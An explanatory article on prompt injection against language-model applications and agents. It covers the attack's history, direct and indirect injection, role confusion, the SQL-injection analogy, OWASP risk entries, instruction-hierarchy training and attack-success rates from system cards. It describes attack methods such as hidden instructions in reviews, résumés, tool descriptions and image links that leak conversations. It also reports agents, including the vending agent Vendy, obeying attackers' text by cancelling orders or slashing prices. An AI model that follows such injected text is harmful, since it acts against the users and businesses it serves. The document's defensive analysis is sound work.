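# Prompt injection that overrides a system prompt, runs code or reaches backend systems

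## What is prompt injection, and what are its three goals?

Prompt injection is the use of text to make a large language model act against the intentions of the developer or user it serves. A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies build these models into customer support, search, email and programming tools. The manipulating text may come from the person using the application, or from someone who has never used it but has left instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, again ranked prompt injection as the top risk to these applications in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*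 (2026).

Security practitioners describe three main goals for prompt injection: overriding the developer's instructions, running code, and using the model to reach backend systems. To change a chatbot's replies, an attacker only needs the model to follow the injected instructions. To run code or read a customer database, the attacker also needs the application to have software that acts on the model's output, and many applications don't.

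### The parts of an application

Suppose an online shop sets up a support assistant. Its developers write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. These might tell the model to discuss only the shop's products and never to promise a refund. A customer then types a question, which is the user message. The surrounding software may add retrieved content, which is text fetched because it looks relevant, such as a product page and its customer reviews. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer, including earlier turns of the conversation. These parts reach the model as one stream, with no enforced boundary between instructions and data.

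On its own, a model only produces text. To let it do more, developers give it descriptions of functions it may request. The model can then produce a tool call, which is structured output containing a function's name and the values to pass to it (for the shop, perhaps "look up an order" and an order number). The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the context, where the model reads it along with everything else. A component that acts on model output is called a sink. Examples include databases, web clients and shells, which run typed commands.

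An agent is a model that makes tool calls repeatedly to complete a task. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps information from one turn to the next and plans its actions toward a goal. An agent's tools may include a web browser, a file system or a payment service. Developers can write tools themselves or connect the agent to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for such connections. The server also supplies a description of each tool, which the model has to read before using the tool. Chu points out that a malicious server can hide instructions in these descriptions to extract sensitive data.

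An attacker can therefore put text in many places. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a software vendor's summary of the current OWASP list, includes retrieved documents, tool output, images, audio and an agent's stored memory among them.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the person using the application types the injected instructions. In the shop, a customer might tell the assistant to disregard its system prompt. In indirect injection, an attacker places the instructions in content that the model later reads. An attacker could post a product review containing instructions for the assistant, and those instructions would enter the context when a different customer asked about the product. That customer may not see anything unusual.

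Whether a sentence is an injection depends on its context as well as its wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. An agent asked only to summarise the document has obeyed an outsider if it sends the report, but an agent told to follow the document's instructions is doing its job. The sender can matter too, since an email asking for details of a stock market listing may be routine from a colleague and an attack from a stranger. This is why the definition refers to intentions. A filter that inspects only the suspicious sentence therefore lacks some of the information it needs to classify it.

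### Early history

The company Preamble found the weakness in GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, while using the model for classification tasks. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble published its account on 22 September, after Riley Goodside had shown the attack in public. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, an article for the security firm NCC Group, Selvi (2022) also dates the report, by Jon Cefalu of Preamble, to May and Goodside's post to September.

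In the demonstration, Goodside prompted GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to output a mocking phrase instead, and GPT-3 output the phrase, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day, 12 September, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), by analogy with SQL injection. In that older attack, a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the database executes part of the input as a command. Developers were assembling GPT-3 prompts in much the same way, by joining their fixed instructions to whatever the user supplied. Willison later credited an earlier use of the term to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had asked on 13 May 2022 whether services built on GPT-3 might suffer an equivalent of SQL injection.

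A live case followed within days, after a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot on 15 September that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Willison recorded that users soon got it to post phrases of their choice, reveal its instructions and produce something close to a political threat. All the published examples are replies that the bot posted.

In *Ignore Previous Prompt* (November 2022), Perez and Ribeiro measured how often such attacks succeed. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its task. In prompt leaking, the attacker makes it print its own instructions. Perez and Ribeiro tried simple handwritten attacks on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's aim, was 58.6% for goal hijacking in their main comparison and 23.6% for prompt leaking.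 Goal hijacking succeeded 70% of the time when the chosen phrase was harmless. Among the five GPT-3 versions they compared, the goal hijacking rate ranged from 13.8% on text-ada-001 to 58.6% on text-davinci-002, so the more capable model was easier to hijack. These results show that the early attacks needed no special skill, but they are not estimates for current models.

Both aims concern only what the model writes. The division came from simple applications, but the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still sorted attackers' objectives into goal hijacking and prompt leaking. By that time, developers had begun to connect models to search engines, email and other services. Prompt injection had until then mostly involved people attacking their own session with a model, but Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) argued in *Not what you've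 signed up for* that if a model reads web pages, a stranger can attack it without access to the application.

They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications they had built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and text on that page influenced the model even when the user could not see it. An attacker might also email the text to a mailbox that a model processes, or trick users into copying it from a website and pasting it into the chat. Pasting is hard to classify because the user enters the injection directly but is also its victim.

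Greshake and colleagues also wrote that retrieved prompts can act as "arbitrary code", an analogy meaning that natural-language instructions steer a model somewhat as a program steers a computer. Remote code execution, in the ordinary security sense, means that an outsider makes a machine run code the outsider chose. A model can follow an outsider's instructions without this happening, and whether it happens depends on the sinks that receive the model's output.

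### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably, and authorities disagree about how the terms relate. OWASP (2023), in the July release candidate of its first list of language-model risks, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection. Willison (2024) objected to this kind of usage. By Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking is an attempt to defeat the safety filters built into a model. An attack is prompt injection only if it targets an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text.

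Others classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The US standards agency NIST did so in a report, and Willison's comment on it, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that NIST was wrong to put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection. According to SC Media, OWASP also treats jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. *Prompt Injection 101* by Blue41, a group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, instead treats jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as one method of achieving it.

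Willison's distinction is more useful for judging what an attacker can do to an application. A customer who gets a shop's assistant to write a poem about politics has broken the shop's rules, though the model's maker may not object. If the customer gets it to explain how to make a weapon, that breaks the maker's safety rules but brings the customer no closer to the shop's order database. The two kinds of attack overlap when one piece of text does both, or when a developer writes safety rules into the system prompt. But a model's resistance to requests for dangerous content is weak evidence that it will ignore instructions in a malicious product review, because those instructions may not look dangerous.

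### The three goals

Overriding the system prompt means getting the model to stop following the developer's standing instructions, or to disclose them. OWASP wrote that the attacker "overwrites" the system prompt, which is slightly misleading. The instructions remain in the context, but the model gives other text more weight. Prompt leaking, in which the model discloses its instructions, is possible only because they are still there.

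To run code, an attacker needs the injected model to produce output that some component will execute or pass to another component for execution. To reach backend systems (the databases and internal services behind an application, which outsiders normally cannot contact), the attacker needs a model that can send requests to them. The model then becomes a confused deputy, a component tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

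OWASP connected these goals as early as 2023. Under its definition of direct injection that year, a user who overrides the system prompt might exploit backend systems through "insecure functions and data stores accessible through the LLM". In one OWASP scenario that covers all three goals, a malicious user tells a support chatbot to forget its instructions, then has it query private data stores and send parameters of the user's choosing to backend functions. OWASP added that the attack, combined with other weaknesses such as poor filtering of the model's output, could lead to remote code execution. *Prompt Injection*, by the penetration-testing firm Secure Ideas, likewise presents overriding the system prompt's protections as a possible way to reach backend functions.

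OWASP's later wording loses some of the important qualification about other weaknesses. In OWASP's *LLM01*, the injected chatbot exploits vulnerable software packages and a backend function that fails to check the model's output, and "this leads to" remote code execution. Both versions require a flaw outside the model, but a hasty reader of the later one could conclude that the injection is enough by itself. The 2023 list had a separate entry, "insecure output handling", for applications that pass model output to other components without scrutiny.

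An attack also doesn't always need to override the system prompt. For example, an email assistant's system prompt may permit it to send messages. If a stranger's email contains a request to forward private correspondence and the assistant complies, it has acted against its user, even though it may not have broken any of its developer's instructions.

The three goals don't cover everything that attackers want. Attackers often want to extract data, which they can do without reaching a backend system. In one scenario from OWASP, a web page contains instructions for the model to include an image in its summary and put a digest of the user's conversation in the image's address. When the user's browser requests the image, it sends the digest to the attacker. Attackers may also want to produce misleading output. For example, a job applicant hides text in a résumé so that the recruiter's model reports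 that the applicant is an excellent candidate. This attack needs no tool call, because the recruiter acts on the output. Greshake and colleagues also listed fraud, the spread of malware and denial of service.

### One assistant in three versions

We can compare the same injection in three versions of the shop's assistant that differ in the application around the model. All three use the same model and system prompt, with product pages and customer reviews in the context. In each version the injection has already succeeded, meaning the model now follows the attacker's text.

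Version A only chats, and the software does nothing with the model's reply except display it as plain text. Version B chats and also runs short scripts that the model writes, for example to work out delivery costs for an unusual parcel. Version C runs no scripts, but it can look up orders through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The shop lets this account read every customer's orders.

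| What the attacker wants | Version A: chat only | Version B: chat and scripts | Version C: chat and order lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override the system prompt | Yes. The assistant may leave its topic, make false promises or reveal its instructions. | Yes, as in A. | Yes, as in A. |
| Run code | No. Nothing executes the reply. | Yes, with whatever access the shop gives to scripts. | No, unless the lookup software has a flaw of its own that turns input into code. |
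| Reach backend systems | No. The model has no connection to them. | Only those that a running script can contact. | Yes. The attacker can obtain any order that the service account may read. |
| Mislead another customer | Yes, through a malicious review. | Yes, as in A. | Yes, and with real order details to make the deception convincing. |

In version A, a customer who injects text directly mostly disrupts their own private conversation. The shop may be embarrassed or face a dispute over a refund that the assistant had no authority to promise. A malicious review does more harm because it can expose other shoppers to a fake customer service phone number.

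In Version B, the same lapse becomes a conventional security problem. According to Aalto University's course page *Security, Limits, and Responsible Use*, executing model-written code on the host machine without sufficient sandboxing amounts to a remote code execution vulnerability. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact. If the shop runs each script in a sandbox with no files or network connection, an attacker gains some computing time, but scripts that run outside a sandbox on a machine that holds the shop's passwords may expose them.

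Version C requires no code from the attacker. The attacker asks for somebody else's order, the model produces a well-formed tool call, and the database returns the order because the service account has permission to query it. Every component except the model works as designed. The damage occurs because that permission is too broad. If the shop restricted each lookup to the signed-in customer's orders, a direct injection would return only orders that customer could already see.

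The "no" entries for version A also depend on the developer's choice to display replies as plain text. Many chat windows render formatting, links and images. OWASP warned in 2023 that a browser may interpret JavaScript in a model's reply, which would run code on the customer's machine. The image scenario above works in any chat window that loads images from outside addresses. A developer who thinks of an assistant as "chat only" may have overlooked what the browser can do with its replies.

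## Why can other text override a system prompt?

In all three versions of the shop's assistant, a customer's message or a malicious review could override the developers' rules. This can happen because the model receives the system prompt as text, in the same form as the message or review.

### From separate messages to one sequence

Developers usually write a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a software library that runs language models, names three common roles. The system role gives directions on how the model should act, the user role holds the person's messages, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. The list keeps these apart, but the model never receives the list. Software converts it first:

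1. A chat template, which is a formatting rule that comes with the model, joins the messages in order. It adds markers that show where a message starts or ends, or who is speaking.
2. For most models, the template adds one more marker at the end to open the assistant's turn.
3. A tokenizer splits the result into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a number. The markers become tokens too.
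4. The model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the model produces a token that ends the reply.

The markers are conventions that a model learns in training. Hugging Face compares two chat models made from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One uses markers around the user's messages, and the other uses a label for each speaker. Either would perform much worse with the wrong markers. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

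Tool results join the same sequence. The format OpenAI (2025) documents for its downloadable gpt-oss models has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The developer message holds what most people call the system prompt, along with descriptions of the available functions. After each tool call, the software adds the result as a tool message and gives the model the whole sequence again. If the shop's assistant looked up product reviews this way, a malicious review would come after the refund rule in the same row of numbers.

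OpenAI also gives an order of priority for conflicting instructions, with system messages first and tool messages last. Developers train models to follow such an instruction hierarchy, but the model has to apply it while predicting tokens, and no separate program checks that it does.

OpenAI warns in its guide that describing a required output format in the prompt only influences the model. To guarantee the format, the developer has to block any token that would break it while the output is being generated. This works because a program can check whether output fits a format. It would be much harder to write such a check for "never promise a refund", because a refund can be promised in many different ways.

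### Why role labels influence a model without binding it

At each step the model estimates the probability of the next token given all earlier tokens, with no separate input for authority. The role markers are among those earlier tokens, so they can change the probabilities, but so can everything else in the context.

Roles began as a formatting trick, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). People typed speaker names into their prompts so that a model would answer a question instead of continuing with another one. Model providers later replaced the typed names with special markers that software inserts and users do not control. An attacker who cannot forge a marker can still imitate the kind of text that normally follows it, and Ye and colleagues tested how much this imitation affects the model internally.

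Ye and colleagues wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles, then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then put real users' messages inside tool markers, where a web page or product review would normally go. Across four models, the classifiers gave an average probability of 76–88% that this was user text, and never more than 20% that it was tool text. The markers had some effect, but much less than the way the text was written.

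Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, and found that it predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, they kept the malicious request the same and varied the text around it. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the request scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time in the group where it scored highest. The surrounding text might also have influenced the model in other ways, although the relationship held when they controlled for the role stated in the text. The classifier experiments covered models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may separate roles better.

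Position in the sequence also matters. Earlier research found that system prompts lose priority as they get longer. Ye and colleagues found that their classifier's score for system text fell steadily with distance from the start, and that adding system markers further along made no difference. If a developer adds a rule to the system prompt after every incident, each new rule may therefore have less effect.

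Current models turn each token number into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a word gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that such models cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection unless something enforces a separation between instructions and data. It compares these models to ordinary computers, which store programs and data in the same memory and need outside enforcement to tell them apart. The proof doesn't show how often attacks will succeed.

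*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token, so the same word enters the model with a different embedding in data than in an instruction. The rotation adds no parameters. After ordinary instruction training, models with this change separated instructions from data better and resisted more attacks in benchmarks, with no loss of performance.

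This is evidence that language models don't have to mix instructions and data completely. Separation still isn't guaranteed, because the model has to learn to treat rotated tokens as data and the application has to know which tokens to rotate. Choosing them is easy for a product review, but harder when a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a document, as in the example from Chang and colleagues.

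### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, and many security professionals still explain it by that comparison. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that the comparison is dangerous.

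SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If the shop's search box pasted customers' text into a command, it would be open to SQL injection. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the customer's text separately, as a value for the gap. The database never interprets that value as part of the command, so if a customer types SQL into the search box, the database only searches for products matching that text.

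According to David C, this fix is possible because a database carries out instructions, whereas it stores data or uses it in a query. Once this boundary exists, software can enforce it for every possible input. A language model only predicts the next token from its input. Developers can train it to give priority to instructions, mark some passages as data or try to detect attacks, but David C regards these as attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. They may make attacks less likely, but they don't enforce the boundary for every input as a parameterised query does.

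David C therefore proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Conventional software can be a confused deputy too. For example, if an office printing service can read every file on a server and prints any file an employee names, a junior employee can use it to obtain the payroll. The service can prevent this by checking whether that employee may read the file. A language model is harder to fix because it can't reliably tell whose request it is acting on. An assistant may treat a request in a review as if it came from the customer or the shop.

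The application around the model can still make that kind of check. In version C of the shop's assistant, the order database could refuse to return other customers' orders, even if injected text had changed the model's output. The NCSC therefore advises designers to limit what a model can do if it follows injected instructions, and not to use a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of language-model risks, similarly said that security must assume AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled" (OWASP, 2026).

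David C writes in one passage that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection, and in another that the risk "can't be mitigated". The evidence favours the first, more cautious claim, because the impossibility proof depends on how current models represent text and ASIDE represents it differently. The practical advice is the same either way for a developer choosing among today's models.

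In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) argue that risks from language models continue older web vulnerabilities. Their survey of 105 studies matches these risks to vulnerabilities in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software flaws. It groups prompt injection with SQL injection, command injection, code injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in another visitor's browser. In each case, the system treats untrusted input as an instruction. The catalogue now also has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, whose title describes a failure to neutralise input when building a prompt.

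Singh and colleagues base each match on four criteria: how hostile input enters, how the system processes it, which security boundary it crosses and what results. Prompt injection closely resembles the older flaws on three of these. They concede that the processing differs, because SQL injection exploits the syntax of a command while prompt injection works through meaning and context. The difference matters a lot because parameterised queries prevent SQL injection at that step. A developer who took the title of CWE-1427 literally might look for a function that neutralises a prompt, but there isn't a reliable one. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because attackers can rephrase a request indefinitely.

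The comparison with older flaws helps a team review an application by a familiar method. The team finds every place where outsiders' text enters, follows it to the model, then checks each component that acts on the output. Some of the flaws it finds will have established fixes. For instance, if a browser runs scripts from a model's reply, the developers can stop it from doing so. Ordinary SQL injection can also return when a model writes database queries. The NCSC's argument is more helpful when the team decides what to entrust to the model, because it discourages them from treating a filter or a carefully worded prompt as a complete fix.

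David C says that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. He fears a similar wave as companies add language models to most of their software, and this time there may be no equivalent fix.

### When an override is worth something

For an attacker to gain from overriding a system prompt, three things generally have to be true:

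- The attacker's text reaches the context, either directly or through content such as a review or an email.
- The model gives that text enough weight to act on it against the developer's instructions.
- The application relies on the system prompt to enforce a rule that matters.

Developers often overlook the third condition because a rule in a system prompt looks like a control. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* describes a bank chatbot whose system prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000, and warns that an attacker who learns the limit could get around it. This follows only if the bank relies on the chatbot to enforce the limit, and in that case an attacker could try to override the rule without seeing its wording. If the payment system checks every transaction, knowing the limit doesn't help an attacker exceed it, and the bank might reasonably publish it.

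The most direct gain from overriding a system prompt is getting around business rules. A customer might get the assistant to promise a refund or a service meant for someone else. The value of the promise depends on whether staff or other software honour it. A refund system that checks the order date will reject an ineligible claim regardless of what the assistant said, although the customer may still have grounds to complain.

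An override can also reveal the system prompt. This is serious if the prompt contains a password, because the attacker can then use the password without further help from the model. Otherwise, the prompt may tell the attacker little new, since according to OWASP, attackers can almost certainly work out many of an assistant's restrictions by using it and observing its replies. OWASP advises against treating a system prompt as a secret or using it as a security control.

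An injection that changes a model's answer matters when someone else relies on that answer. The job applicant who hides text in a résumé, an example David C also uses, gains an interview only if the recruiter trusts the model's assessment. The hiring software uses a model to assess applicants from text they wrote themselves. A recruiter who reads every résumé anyway would be harder to fool.

An attacker gains almost nothing from an override when nobody else sees the result, the prompt contains no secrets and other software enforces the important rules. Many of the attacks that Perez and Ribeiro measured make a model print a phrase of the attacker's choice, which would have little effect in a private chat. The same weakness can embarrass a company when the model posts from a public account, as happened with the recruitment startup's Twitter bot in 2022. Attack success rates measure how often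 the model followed the attacker's instructions, not how much the attacker would have gained.

### From System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure

OWASP's 2025 list had a separate entry for system prompt leakage. In the 2026 edition, released on 3 August, that entry became Hidden Context Exposure (OWASP, 2026). Hidden context is everything the application gives the model but does not intend the user to see. It includes the system prompt, descriptions of tools and their parameters, retrieved company policies and other instructions from developers.

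The wider scope reflects how applications now assemble their prompts. An agent's context may contain dozens of tool descriptions, and these can be more useful to an attacker than the system prompt. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's article that quotes the new list, explains that OWASP treats exposure as amplifying other risks. For example, an attacker who knows the rules behind an assistant's behaviour can write a more targeted injection. OWASP's severity scale for the entry runs from informational to critical. At the critical level, disclosure combined with other flaws can lead to remote code execution or large-scale data theft.

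*Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the training company SecureFlag, describes three scenarios that help explain that range. In the first, a support chatbot's instructions reveal the internal code for premium customers, and an attacker uses it to impersonate one. In the second, the attacker steals a key to an outside service from the context and uses it elsewhere. In the third, the attacker obtains only the names and parameters of the chatbot's tools, which breaks no rule by itself but provides specific targets for later attempts.

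Some evidence suggests that assistants give away this kind of information. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, reports on research into more than 170 real assistants by Akamai, which sells protection against such probing. An assistant might refuse a direct request for sensitive information but still describe its tools, its sources and the limits of what it would do. Meiri doesn't say how many assistants did this or how often it led to a successful attack, so the research supports the warning but gives little basis for estimating harm.

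The 2025 version of the entry already told developers not to keep secrets in the system prompt or depend on it for security. The 2026 version extends this advice to all hidden context. Developers should assume that outsiders can discover it, SC Media reports, and should never make it the only control on who may do what. In the shop, an attacker might learn that the order lookup tool accepts a customer number. This is harmless if the lookup service checks that the number belongs to the signed-in customer. If the only safeguard is a sentence in the tool's description, the attacker knows which rule to override and what to ask for.

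## How well do models hold to the system prompt under attack?

Keeping passwords and permissions out of the system prompt limits the damage from an override, but a company still needs to know how often the model will fail to resist one. AI companies publish some evidence in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's automated tests, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The share of successful attacks therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. When users tried to override higher-priority instructions directly, Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts.

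The models that OpenAI brought to ChatGPT in October resisted indirect injection less well than Astra. In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 鲍 reports resistance rates of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, the version for paying users, and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, the free version. In these tests, an indirect attack was about 14 times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Astra, and about 20 times as likely against Luna.

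Newer models aren't always more robust, either. OpenAI found that the two GPT-6.2 models it released in November resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier models, and then adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). That finding doesn't show that they resist injection less well.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI gets these results partly by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) introduced this order of priority, with system messages first, user messages second and tool results last. OpenAI later placed the developer's message between the system and user messages.

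*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the hierarchy as a way of narrowing down the replies a model may give. The model starts with every possible reply and goes through the roles from the highest priority to the lowest. At each role, it keeps only the replies that also satisfy that role's instructions. If none of the remaining replies do, it ignores that role's instructions and keeps all the remaining replies.

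Suppose the shop's developers forbid refund promises and a customer asks for an answer in French. The assistant can follow both instructions, so it should answer in French. If the customer asks for a refund promise, the instructions conflict, and the assistant should follow the developers' rule.

Read literally, this definition does little against an injection that doesn't conflict with any other instruction. A malicious review might ask the assistant to recommend a certain phone number. If neither the developers nor the customer mentioned phone numbers, the assistant could recommend it without disobeying either of them, so the definition would allow the review's instruction. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) goes further and states that a model should ignore malicious instructions in a tool's output. The model then has to recognise which instructions are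 malicious, and as Chang and colleagues pointed out, that depends on the context.

IH-Challenge, which OpenAI released in March 2026, is a set of exercises for teaching models the hierarchy by reinforcement learning. A grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each exercise contains a higher-priority message with a rule, an empty slot for a lower-priority message that tries to make the model break the rule, and a short program that checks the reply. The rule might be to answer only "yes" or "no", include a certain word or keep a PIN secret.

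During training, a second language model, the attacker, fills the slot. It writes a message, tries it on the model in training, sees the score and revises the message, until it stops or runs out of tries. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and the program scores the answers. The attacker doesn't learn from one exercise to the next, but its messages still get harder because it revises them against a model that keeps improving.

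Guo and colleagues kept the rules simple because a model might fail a difficult exercise without having obeyed the attacker. A program can also check a simple rule whatever the attacker writes, whereas a language model acting as judge makes mistakes that the model in training can learn to exploit. But software could often enforce such simple rules anyway, so the training is only worth doing if it also helps models follow rules like "never promise a refund", which a short program can't check.

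A model might also learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up. It would then do well on every exercise about secrets but be useless to many honest customers. One group of exercises therefore contains harmless requests that look forbidden, and the program counts a refusal as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left this group out, the model's average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its score on tests for unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

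They trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on the full set and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Averaged over 16 benchmarks, the share of prompts on which the model kept to the higher-priority rule rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The individual results varied a lot:

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the developer's rule against a user's request | 83% | 95% |
| Keeps the system message's rule against the developer's | 86% | 86% |
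| Resists attacks from the online game Tensor Trust (developer against user) | 76% | 91% |
| Resists OpenAI's own fixed set of prompt injections | 44% | 100% |
| Resists CyberSecEval 2, an academic benchmark | 88% | 91% |
| Wins chat comparisons against OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |
| Matches users' preferences in style | 46% | 40% |

The effect of training on IH-Challenge carried over to some extent to other tests, most of which used tasks that were not in the training and had rules too loose for a program to check. The benefit against prompt injection is less clear, because resistance rose by 56 percentage points on OpenAI's own set of attacks but by only three on CyberSecEval 2.

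The last two rows of the table show a tradeoff, as both scores fell. OpenAI's article lists them under the heading "No capability regressions", but Guo and colleagues acknowledge slight regressions.

### An attacker that learns

Guo and colleagues ended their paper by asking what would happen if the attacker and defender trained at the same time. In July 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company built it because existing ways of searching for weaknesses did not scale and its latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used tests.

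GPT-Red sends a prompt to a target model, reads the response and adjusts its next attempt, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red* (2026) describes. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another, and rewarded it whenever it got a defending model to violate a higher-priority instruction. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 to resist them.

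OpenAI added the results of its prompt-injection tests to the GPT-5.6 system card in August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the other two versions of the model. Direct attacks by GPT-Red succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. One technique that worked on GPT-5.1 in more than 95% of attempts worked on Sol in fewer than 10%.

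Indirect attacks on Sol therefore succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones. The two tests used different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But indirect attacks are also harder to resist, because an agent has to read a web page or email closely to do its job while ignoring any text that an attacker wrote for the agent.

OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack Vendy, an agent that ran a vending machine in one of its offices. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red got Vendy to cancel another customer's order and to cut its prices, in one case offering an item worth over $100 for 50 cents. Like version C of the shop's assistant, Vendy could act on the business without a person's approval. A minimum price set in ordinary software would have prevented the 50-cent offer, however persuasive GPT-Red was.

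These results make it harder to interpret Astra's 99.79%. OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach to both train and test Astra, and a model may resist a familiar attacker better than a new one. The same system card includes an external check by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. It used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that wrote code, called tools or operated a computer. Given 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was again clearly more robust, but by a factor of about three instead of 18.

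### Why can't we rank the companies by these figures?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its own attack success rates. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes a rate of 0.41% in coding tasks from the June system card for Claude Fable 5, against 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The 0.41% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's figures of 0.21% for Astra and 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's test allowed an adaptive attacker 200 attempts per scenario, while OpenAI's figures are averages over attacks by a different attacker on a different mix of tasks.

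How often attacks succeed can depend heavily on the task. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results vary just as much. In another test from the Astra system card, OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task and let it find a simulated message board with messages encouraging it to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. Sol followed the messages 52% of the time, and Astra never did. Sol's failure rate for indirect injection was 3.77%. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message board test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is no more typical of ordinary use than 3.77% is.

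Companies also differ in whether they test a model by itself or with filters and other safeguards around it. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the safeguards it uses in production, but Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

An outside benchmark removes some of these differences, but companies can still choose which results to emphasise. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which describes a review by outside researchers, reports that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injections in some areas. The reviewers say that Anthropic disclosed these declines but put them beneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.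 Both accounts of Mythos 5 can be correct, because a model can improve on one set of attacks and get worse on another.

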